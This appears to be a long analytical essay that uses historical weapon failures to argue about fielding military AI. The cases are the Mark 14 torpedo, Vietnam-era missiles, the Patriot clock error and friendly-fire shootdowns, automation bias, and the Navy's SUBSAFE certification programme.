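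Supporters of speed could answer that few military systems can fail so badly, and that the rest should not have to wait for the most dangerous ones. That is a good argument for sorting systems by whether their failures can be undone. Hegseth's memorandum instead applies the same rule about risk to office assistants, whose mistakes a clerk can often correct the next day, and to AI agents that help plan and carry out strikes.

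## Torpedoes and missiles that failed in combat

Faults that troops find in a weapon during combat can take engineers much longer to correct than the weeks that supporters of rapid fielding expect. The US Navy took the Mark 14 torpedo to war in December 1941 after very little testing, and needed 21 months to make it dependable. American airmen over Vietnam waited even longer for missiles that worked. In the 1991 Gulf War, a software correction reached one air defence unit a day too late.

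### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 torpedo was the main weapon of American submarines. Navies protected the sides of their ships with armour and watertight compartments, so the torpedo's designers wanted it to pass under the hull and explode a few feet below the keel. A magnetic exploder would detect the ship's steel and set off the warhead. If the torpedo struck the ship instead, a contact exploder would set it off.

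The navy rarely fired live torpedoes in tests. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, a torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine. Few officers would risk destroying one during the Depression. Cox (2017), in *H-008-3*, a history from the navy's historical office, wrote that before the war the navy never tested a production torpedo against an actual target. As Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* explains, crews practised with water-filled heads and set the torpedo to run under the target ship, so one that ran too deep still passed the test. The navy fired the magnetic exploder live only in 1926, when it shot two torpedoes at an old submarine. WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo* records that one blew the submarine in two and the other passed underneath without exploding. One success in two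 tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 percent to 99 percent.

In service the torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, for two reasons. The navy had adjusted its depth gear using test heads that weighed less than live warheads. The gear also measured depth from the water pressure on the torpedo's skin near the tail, where the fast flow of water lowered the pressure. The reading was therefore too shallow, and the gear steered the torpedo down. Engineers at the torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, checked the depth with a pressure recorder in the test head, but the recorder happened to sit at a spot with almost the same error, so both instruments gave similar wrong depths. A test in a tank of still water would not have exposed the error, because it appears only when the torpedo is moving. It grows with the square of the speed and was nearly twice as large at 46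 knots as at 33. Developers who grade one AI model's answers with another model trained on the same data could similarly miss errors that both models share.

Newport's own tests in October 1941 suggested a depth error of four feet, but nobody told the submarine commands. The Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for the navy's weapons, ordered more tests, got four feet again, and notified the whole submarine force only at the end of April 1942. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, wanted a measurement that did not rely on pressure. In June his crews fired torpedoes through a fishing net and measured the depth of the holes. A torpedo that USS *Skipjack* had set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25, and the firings as a whole suggested an error of about 11 feet. By then, Pacific submarines had used more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production. The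 bureau criticised the method but accepted a ten-foot error in August, after the head of the navy, Admiral Ernest King, intervened. It sent out conversion kits late that year.

The magnetic exploder reacted to changes in the horizontal part of the earth's magnetic field, which a steel ship distorts. It worked best where the field slopes steeply, as at Newport, and poorly in the tropics, where the field is nearly level and American submarines did much of their fighting. Some torpedoes failed to explode and others exploded early. In April 1943 USS *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range. Seven were on course to hit but exploded early, lightly damaging one ship. The British and German navies had quickly given up on similar devices. The bureau denied the problem, then issued complicated settings for different latitudes. Nearly all captains asked to switch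 the device off, but their superiors refused. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, collected captains' reports and decoded Japanese radio messages that described premature explosions. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, had the device switched off on 24 June 1943. The separate command in the Southwest Pacific did not do so until December.

Torpedoes now reached enemy ships and struck them without exploding. In July USS *Tinosa* fired eleven duds under nearly perfect conditions, according to the Defense Media Network. Lockwood ordered test firings at an underwater cliff in Hawaii and drop tests, which confirmed that the exploder was defective. The best shots were the most likely to fail, because a torpedo that hit squarely took a harder blow than one that hit at an angle. Technicians who took a dud apart found bent guide pins. The same exploder had worked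 in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots a square hit had nearly twice the force and bent the pins, so the firing mechanism could miss the caps that set off the charge. Lighter parts made of aluminium alloy fixed the fault in September 1943, according to NavWeaps. The bureau responded promptly this time, but mechanics at Pearl Harbor had already made their own repairs before its answer arrived.

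### How the faults hid one another

A torpedo that passes under a ship doesn't test its contact exploder. Suppose that of 100 well-aimed torpedoes only 30 run at the right depth, that half of those explode early, and that half of the remaining 15 are duds. About 7 work. Only about 8 of the 93 failures are duds, so the contact exploder seems like a minor problem, although it fails in half the torpedoes that hit. If engineers correct the depth, 50 torpedoes explode early, 25 are duds and 25 work. The torpedoes work more than three times as often, but crews also see three times as many duds. Something like this happened in 1942 and 1943, when premature explosions and duds increased sharply once torpedoes ran at the proper depth.

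Human behaviour also hid the faults. The bureau at first blamed the captains, and the navy relieved some of them of command. Other captains switched off the magnetic exploder once they were out of sight of land. Cox writes that they then exaggerated the size of the ships they had attacked to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. This counts against the argument that forces learn fastest in the field, because operators who expect blame for a weapon's failures send engineers reports that make it look better than it is.

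The crews noticed and suffered from the Mark 14's failures, but only the bureau and Newport could order a redesign. Newport had held a monopoly on developing and making torpedoes since 1923, and its secrecy kept some crews from fully understanding the weapon. The Naval Submarine League says that submariners later exaggerated their part in the repairs. It also credits the magnetic exploder with some, perhaps much, of the 1.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping that submarines sank before September 1943.

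Problems peculiar to American bureaucracy can't fully explain why American torpedoes failed, because German torpedoes had almost the same set of faults. Germany court-martialled and punished four senior officers over them.

Japan did find its torpedoes' faults before the war. Its navy fired them at real target ships, and the resulting Type 93 was reliable and had a far longer range than American torpedoes. It sank seven US cruisers and nine destroyers. It also carried compressed oxygen, which the British and American navies had considered too dangerous. At Midway, the crew of the cruiser *Mikuma* kept its Type 93s aboard during an air attack, and the torpedoes exploded and destroyed the ship. Testing a weapon for reliability therefore does not necessarily make it safe for the crew that carries it.

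Untested precautions could make matters worse. To protect the Mark 13, an air-dropped torpedo, the US Navy told pilots to fly low and slowly, which exposed them to enemy fighters and anti-aircraft guns. Tests after the Battle of Midway showed that these restrictions increased the damage to the torpedo because they made it hit the water at a flat angle.

### Missiles over Vietnam

By the early 1960s, American planners expected fighters to destroy enemy aircraft with missiles at long range. The F-4 Phantom, the main US fighter over North Vietnam, had no built-in gun at first. It carried the Sparrow, which follows radar reflections from the target, and the Sidewinder, which homes on heat. The table compares pre-war predictions reported in *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine 2020) with combat results from CSBA's *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn’t Always Dominate the Battlefield*.

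| Share of missiles that hit | Sparrow | Sidewinder |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from operational tests | 71% | 65% |
| Vietnam, 1965–68 | 8% | 16% |
| Vietnam, 1972–73 | 11% | 19% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 51% | 67% |

Testers had fired almost entirely at drones that flew high and did not turn, and had modified many of them to reflect radar more strongly. In combat, the targets were small, agile MiG fighters, often flying at low altitude. The test missiles had also been handled and stored carefully. When one failed anyway, officials blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test, although poor maintenance also causes misses in combat. Discarding such failures can by itself inflate the hit rate. If a missile hits 40 times in 100 and testers discard 40 of the 60 misses, the reported rate rises from 40 to 67 percent.

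The Air Force replaced its early Sidewinders with the Falcon, a heat-seeking missile of its own. Once a pilot armed the Falcon, its coolant lasted two minutes, and then the missile was useless. A pilot in a dogfight therefore had to guess when a chance to shoot would come. Angevine reports that within three months the Air Force decided to withdraw the Falcon from the fighters that had switched to it, and had to rewire them to carry Sidewinders again.

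In 1968 the navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why its air-to-air missiles were failing. The Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault report, found about one kill for every ten attempts to fire. Ault's team divided a Sparrow missile shot into steps that must all succeed and compared three settings.

| Chance of success | New missiles in production tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
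|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's control system and missile guidance | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Missile motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew shoots correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole shot | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The last row is the product of the four above it. Restoring any one step to its production-test level would have raised success in combat to between 14 and 27 percent, so no single repair could have fixed the Sparrow. Most of the decline appeared outside combat, in firings in the United States, where success fell from 57 to 23 percent. The navy could have discovered this part of the decline in peacetime by having ordinary crews fire missiles that had been through the usual storage and handling.

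Ault's team found that the radar-guided missile system's performance had improved for years while its reliability stayed roughly constant and unacceptably low. They wanted to freeze the designs and concentrate on reliability, even if that meant giving up all but essential performance gains, which is an engineer's version of the argument for complementarity. They also complained that earlier reviews had repeatedly made some of the same recommendations without achieving the desired results. While the team was working, the navy fired another twelve Sparrows in combat, and none of them shot down an aircraft.

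The report also recommended better training, and the navy opened its Top Gun school within months. Instructors there flew aircraft that resembled MiGs and told students to prefer the Sidewinder. When the air war resumed in 1972, navy F-4 crews shot down 24 MiGs, 23 of them with Sidewinders, for two losses. The Air Force, which had concentrated on technical fixes, shot down 48 for 24 losses. Two more losses would have halved the navy's 12-to-1 ratio, but Air Force crews themselves gave training as the main reason for the gap.

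Better missiles helped too. The Navy's latest Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 firings. It did not fit Air Force launchers, so the Air Force rushed its own new version into service after testing it under highly controlled conditions, the same mistake as before the war. The Air Force version produced four kills in 31 attempted launches in the last four months of 1972. Two-thirds of the Sparrows that the two services fired in this period malfunctioned, and the Navy was winning mostly because it had learned not to rely on them.

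### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to hold it. The loss came to about 0.0000000954 seconds per count. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error grew to

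$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}.$$

The radar used the time and the target's speed to predict where a Scud would appear next, and searched only a window around that point. At about 2,000 metres per second, the speed that GAO's figures imply, a clock error of 0.343 seconds shifts the window by 687 metres. The system would lose a target once the window had shifted by half its size, or 137 metres. That took about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

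Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot at aircraft and to move after a few hours in one place, too short a time for the error to matter much. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in place and ran almost continuously against much faster targets. Israeli crews attached data recorders to their batteries, and on 11 February the US Army received their measurements, which showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. American commanders had refused to use recorders because they feared the devices would shut the system down.

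The Army released corrected software on 16 February, five days after receiving the data, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer was a simpler remedy, available from the start. It set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so three restarts a day would have taken less than five minutes in total. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. It had assumed that nobody ran the system long enough to lose a target, and it never used the Israeli data to work out the limit. The 20 percent shift in eight hours implied a 50 percent shift, enough to lose a target, in 20 hours.

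A correct clock might not have saved the barracks. GAO also examined the evidence of Theodore Postol, a professor of national security policy, who held that Patriots had destroyed no Scud warheads at all during the war. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) summarises his case. (In 2003 the Patriot failed in the opposite way, by shooting down friendly aircraft.)

### A fuze that worked

The Bureau of Ordnance, which resisted complaints about the Mark 14, also backed the proximity fuze, one of the most successful weapons of the war. The fuze is a small radio set in the nose of a shell. It sends out radio waves, picks up their reflection from an aircraft and explodes the shell within about 70 feet of the target, so gunners no longer need a direct hit or an exact time setting. Many people had thought of the idea, but the electronics had to survive being fired from a gun.

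American scientists started work on the proximity fuze in the summer of 1940. According to the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, they first tested ordinary vacuum tubes by dropping them onto concrete and armour plate. They then built a gun from a gas pipe, fired tubes straight up from a farmyard and dug them up to see what had broken. The first complete fuzes did badly on the navy's range in September 1941, mostly because they exploded early, and engineers traced much of the trouble to interference between two filaments in one tube. By January 1942 slightly more than half worked, which the navy considered good enough to bring in a manufacturer.

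Tests of the VT fuze became more realistic as production approached. *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history from Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that ran the project, describes firings first over water, then at an aircraft hanging from a balloon, and finally at radio-controlled drones. In August 1942 the cruiser USS *Cleveland*, with a crew made up mostly of recruits, destroyed all three of its drones on the first day of a planned three-day trial. The first kill in combat came on 5 January 1943. Inspectors withdrew a tenth of early production and flew it across the country for testing. Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History* puts the number of fuzes used in wartime tests at 1.8 million out of 22 million, or about 8 percent.

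About 70 percent of the fuzes worked, in trials and in combat. The engineers could tolerate ordinary duds, which only wasted a shell, but an explosion near the muzzle could kill the gun crew, so they allowed no more than one in a million rounds. Advocates of fast fielding can fairly cite the fuze as an example, since it went from first experiments to combat in about two and a half years and entered production with known defects. However, the navy knew the rate of those defects because it kept measuring it.

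Money explains part of the contrast. The Mark 14's designers worked on Depression budgets, while the fuze had wartime funding and a simple shell to carry it. Still, at the pre-war price, 20 live shots in peacetime would have cost $200,000, while the 800 torpedoes that submarines fired before the net tests cost about $8 million. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* calls the first two years of war the Mark 14's real test period. For both the torpedo and the early Sparrow, the original failure came from unrealistic peacetime testing rather than wartime haste. War can even help by releasing money for tests that a peacetime budget would not cover.

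### Defeat, victory and the cases nobody remembers

Reliability mattered a great deal in each of these cases, but it did not decide who won. The United States won its Pacific war despite its faulty torpedoes, and Japan lost even though it had the better torpedo from the beginning. Once the American torpedoes worked, US submarines did enormous damage to Japanese shipping. American industry could replace wasted weapons, and the war lasted 45 months, long enough to benefit from a repair that took 21 months. A smaller state, or one in a six-week war, might have had to fight to the end with the faulty version.

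It is also hard to say how typical these cases are, because failures are investigated more often than successes. Auditors examined the clock at Dhahran because 28 soldiers had died, and a battery that shot down its target would not have prompted an inquiry. Even the Sidewinder is better known for its misses over Vietnam than for its later record, although Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, argues that its simple design allowed steady improvement throughout the Cold War. Tests can also stop a bad weapon before it is used in battle. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes the US Navy's electromagnetic rail gun, which officials and manufacturers called revolutionary. The navy cancelled it in 2021, after 15 years and about $500 million, because barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

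The same article gives reasons to think overconfidence is common: services compete for money, programme managers exaggerate to get it, and a "can-do" culture discourages doubt. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* also found flawed testing in several defence programmes. Some had tested against inaccurate models, and some had not tested a system's parts together.

A lack of reported problems also does not prove that a weapon works. The Mark 10 torpedo, the Mark 14's predecessor, entered service in 1915 and had a good reputation, but it ran four feet too deep. The navy did not warn its submarine crews until January 1942.

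## Air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft

The Mark 14 and the Sparrow mostly failed to hit the enemy, but an air defence missile can work perfectly and still kill the wrong people. American crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British and a US jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and another US jet over the Red Sea in 2024. In all four cases people were at the controls and could have held fire. An incoming missile may leave a crew only a minute to decide, so armed forces have to choose how much of the decision to leave to a computer. A human check can catch a mistake, but it also gives a real missile time to get closer.

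### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar signals), mainly by how they fly. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. This exchange, called identification friend or foe (IFF), can confirm a friend but not an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

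The next step depends on the operating mode. The table follows *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with the Army's air defence systems for more than 35 years.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify | The radar and computer do this | The same |
| Identify | Operators add outside information, such as reports from other units | The same, if they have time |
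| Decide | The system waits until an operator authorises the launch | The system launches unless an operator stops it |
| After launch | An operator can abort the missile in flight | The same |

Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews had official guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step themselves.

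### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The programmed criteria covered the many such missiles in use around the world and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

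The Tornado did not respond to the battery's IFF signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery's crew had not loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

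The crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) adds that the command's investigators found no negligence. The crew and the computer had both done what the Army required of them, so a system can reliably meet its requirements and still shoot down the wrong aircraft if those requirements are wrong.

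Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once. The step added as a human check therefore triggered the launch. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

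An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment that Hawley attributes to hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined both incidents. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that US air defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries had to pick out nine missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control, and new software, displays and training to make that control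 effective.

### How the Army came to trust the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Hawley thinks the Army's training instilled it in its crews. After 1991, he writes, self-congratulation over the Patriot's performance against Iraqi Scuds led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. If Theodore Postol was right that Patriots destroyed no Scud warheads in the Gulf War, this trust was based on a mistaken belief that the system had performed well.

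The Army then cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews. It also prepared them mainly for ballistic missiles, and *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". Operational tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified objects. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that developers never fully corrected this and that operator training did not incorporate the test results. Crews drilled routines until they performed them well, and mistook this for readiness. The Army's board of inquiry called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

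Even good crews would have struggled, because monitoring dulls attention and a crew needs time to work out what is happening when something goes wrong. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. Training may not fully solve the problem. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from aviation that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

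Hawley has some stake in this account, since he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. But the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board criticised much the same things, and the British inquiry independently named training and firing doctrine as contributing factors.

The case counts against the expectation that military demand will produce safe weapons. The fault had appeared in tests and could kill friendly aircrew, and the Army had more than a decade between the wars to deal with it. One possible explanation is that the Army owned the batteries while other services flew most of the jets, so the people best placed to fix the fault were not the most at risk from it. A battery crew's instinct for survival also favours firing, because the crew is in danger if it hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile, which homes in on its radar.

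The IFF problem went unsolved for even longer. In 1995 the Defense Science Board called fratricide a serious long-term problem but saw no crisis that required extraordinary action. Its later panel on the Patriot was "puzzled" that such a well-known defect had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

### When the crew makes the mistake

Too much trust in automation does not seem to be the whole problem. The US Navy's experience with Aegis, the computerised combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, suggests that people can shoot down the wrong aircraft even when the system leaves the decision to them.

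On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and picked up its civilian transponder code, but sailors in the control room reported the code of an Iranian F-14 fighter and then said the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain, who had less than four minutes to decide, fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's reports and suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their screens.

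The crew was wrong even though the computer was right, but the system's design did not help them. The large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents that the forces tend to blame on crews.

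The crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake with much worse data. On the night of 21 December 2024, the ship was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed a plane's length or two behind the other jet. The *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

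Several means of identifying the jets had failed. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had broken down repeatedly over several weeks, yet the sailors on watch did not know it was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. Observers on board believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

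The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it directed, and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames the shootdown on this lack of joint training, on weak cohesion in the group and on a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is wrong. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

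Investigators judged that the captain of the *Gettysburg* was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Having people decide whether to fire made the ship no safer than a Patriot in automatic mode, because they had no independent way to tell that their screens were wrong. The *Vincennes* had better information on board, but it did not reach the captain. In each case, somebody had the authority to stop the weapon but lacked the accurate picture of the situation needed to control it.

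### What a wrong shot costs a force

The two Patriot shootdowns destroyed two coalition aircraft and killed three people, a small part of the coalition's strength, but the reaction to them weakened its defences more. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which controls air defence in a war zone, took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They now needed specific permission for every shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that. Hawley says the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came, so the decision did the coalition no harm. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017. The batteries could still shoot down missiles, but commanders no longer let them fire without permission, which is good evidence for the claim that an untrustworthy weapon loses its military value.

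Pilots have reason to fear their own side's defences too. In a third incident in 2003, a US jet attacked a Patriot battery. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the jet, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board says the battery was "believed to be an enemy" system, so the attack did not exactly show distrust of friendly defences. After the *Gettysburg* incident, investigators found aircrew upset that nobody was trying to prevent another. It is harder to show that pilots changed their routes to avoid friendly batteries. The board did recommend safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would limit where pilots can fly and would work only if planners knew where the batteries were. The Tornado had followed the published return procedure, which did not allow for the Patriots' positions.

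The *Gettysburg* incident exposed an IFF software fault that also affected other Navy ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. More than 30 of its warships had taken part in the fighting, so the fault might have led to the loss of more aircraft.

American forces lost at least four more jets to friendly fire during the conflict with Iran in 2026, but it is not yet clear whether automation played any part. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es on the morning of 2 March, local time, and all six crew survived. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that the cause was under investigation. An F-16 was lost on 4 December to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

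### What holding fire costs

An air defence battery can shoot down friendly aircraft or fail to stop enemy missiles, and it can't rule out the first mistake by never firing without also letting every missile through. The 2003 Iraq war is unusual because figures are available for both mistakes. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

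Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. Across 41,000 sorties, those two mistakes amount to about one in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, only about one engagement in 450 would have been wrong. With nine missiles, keeping wrong engagements to one in 100 would have required the batteries to mistake only one sortie in about 450,000. Few classifiers are that accurate, so a second source of information is very useful when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft in the air.

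Ten of the 11 engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those targets were real missiles. The other was against a supposed anti-radiation missile, which was actually the Tornado. One case proves little, but it supports the British inquiry's complaint about the broad criteria. It also suggests that a crew needs to know how often the computer is right about a particular kind of track, not just how often it is right overall.

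How sure a crew should be before it fires depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the loss from shooting down a friend or a civilian, and M the loss from letting a missile through. If firing always stops the missile, a crew should fire when the chance that the track is hostile exceeds

$$p^{*} = \frac{F}{F + M}.$$

Mistakenly shooting down a Tornado kills two people. The Scud that got past a Patriot with a faulty clock in 1991 killed 28. With those figures, the crew should fire at anything with more than about a 7 percent chance of being hostile, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down carried 290 people, while an Iraqi attack on the frigate USS *Stark* the year before had killed 37 sailors. The captain of the *Vincennes* needed to be about 89 percent sure if all lives count equally, but hardly sure at all if he counted only his own crew.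 A force that wants its weapons to spare civilians therefore has to write that into its rules, because a crew's fear for its own safety will not lead it to hold fire.

A crew with a minute to decide has time to spend 20 seconds checking one track, but if ten missiles arrive together, it can check only three of them. Hawley therefore accepts that a mass attack with ballistic missiles requires a high degree of automation, and he warns that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn from experience with difficult and ambiguous cases when to trust the computer and when to check it. The Army has since begun to teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that it had not made the courses much longer and still moved operators on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes kept occurring in tests, especially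 when events did not follow the script.

Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* against autonomous weapons in close ground combat, but allows that they may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. Yet the Tornado was following a published route at nearly 18,000 feet when the Patriot hit it, and the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* both fired over water. These crews were misled because they could not tell from a dot on a screen who was flying the aircraft, not because of the kind of clutter found in a city street. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft was broken, lacked the necessary code or was misread by the crew.

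## Submarine safety programmes that kept the fleet fighting

The US Army had more than a decade to fix the Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but did not. The US Navy, by contrast, adopted rules in 1963 that restricted a submarine until its builders could prove it was sound, while the Soviet Union was building nuclear submarines as fast as it could. The navy has never lost a submarine that fully met those rules. The Soviet fleet had looser safety practices during the same arms race and many more accidents.

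### The loss of USS Thresher

USS *Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving nuclear submarines. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who later oversaw the navy's technical requirements for submarine safety, gave Congress the navy's best reconstruction of the sinking (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, shutting down the reactor and cutting propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked the pipes.

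*Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* uses underwater sound recordings to argue that an electrical failure came first and shut down the reactor. Both accounts end with ice forming in the ballast system.

The navy already knew that some of *Thresher*'s joints were bad. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship. They found 14 percent substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in all, but the submarine went to sea anyway. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that investigators found few or no records of some of the work. The investigators also concluded that the navy's risk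 management had not advanced as fast as its submarines.

### How SUBSAFE works

Fifty-four days after the sinking, the navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. Its two aims are to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan calls even the success of the mission only a "side benefit". Leveson thinks the extra rigour was acceptable because it applies only to the parts that keep the submarine watertight or bring it back up.

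The navy certifies those parts on "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact that someone else can verify from observations, measurements or tests. It will not certify even a perfect weld without a record of the work and its tests. SUBSAFE does not use estimates of the probability of failure, because usually nobody can verify them.

Auditors check the records against the ship. NASA (2002) describes a "vertical audit", in which they choose a critical component and ask who installed it, who inspected the work, what training those people had, who witnessed the tests and where the metal came from. A submarine leaving a long overhaul gets at least three such audits. Most members of an audit team come from other SUBSAFE facilities and take what they learn back with them. Any later repair to a certified part requires a new record, and the workers must sign to confirm that they have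 restored the part to its certified condition.

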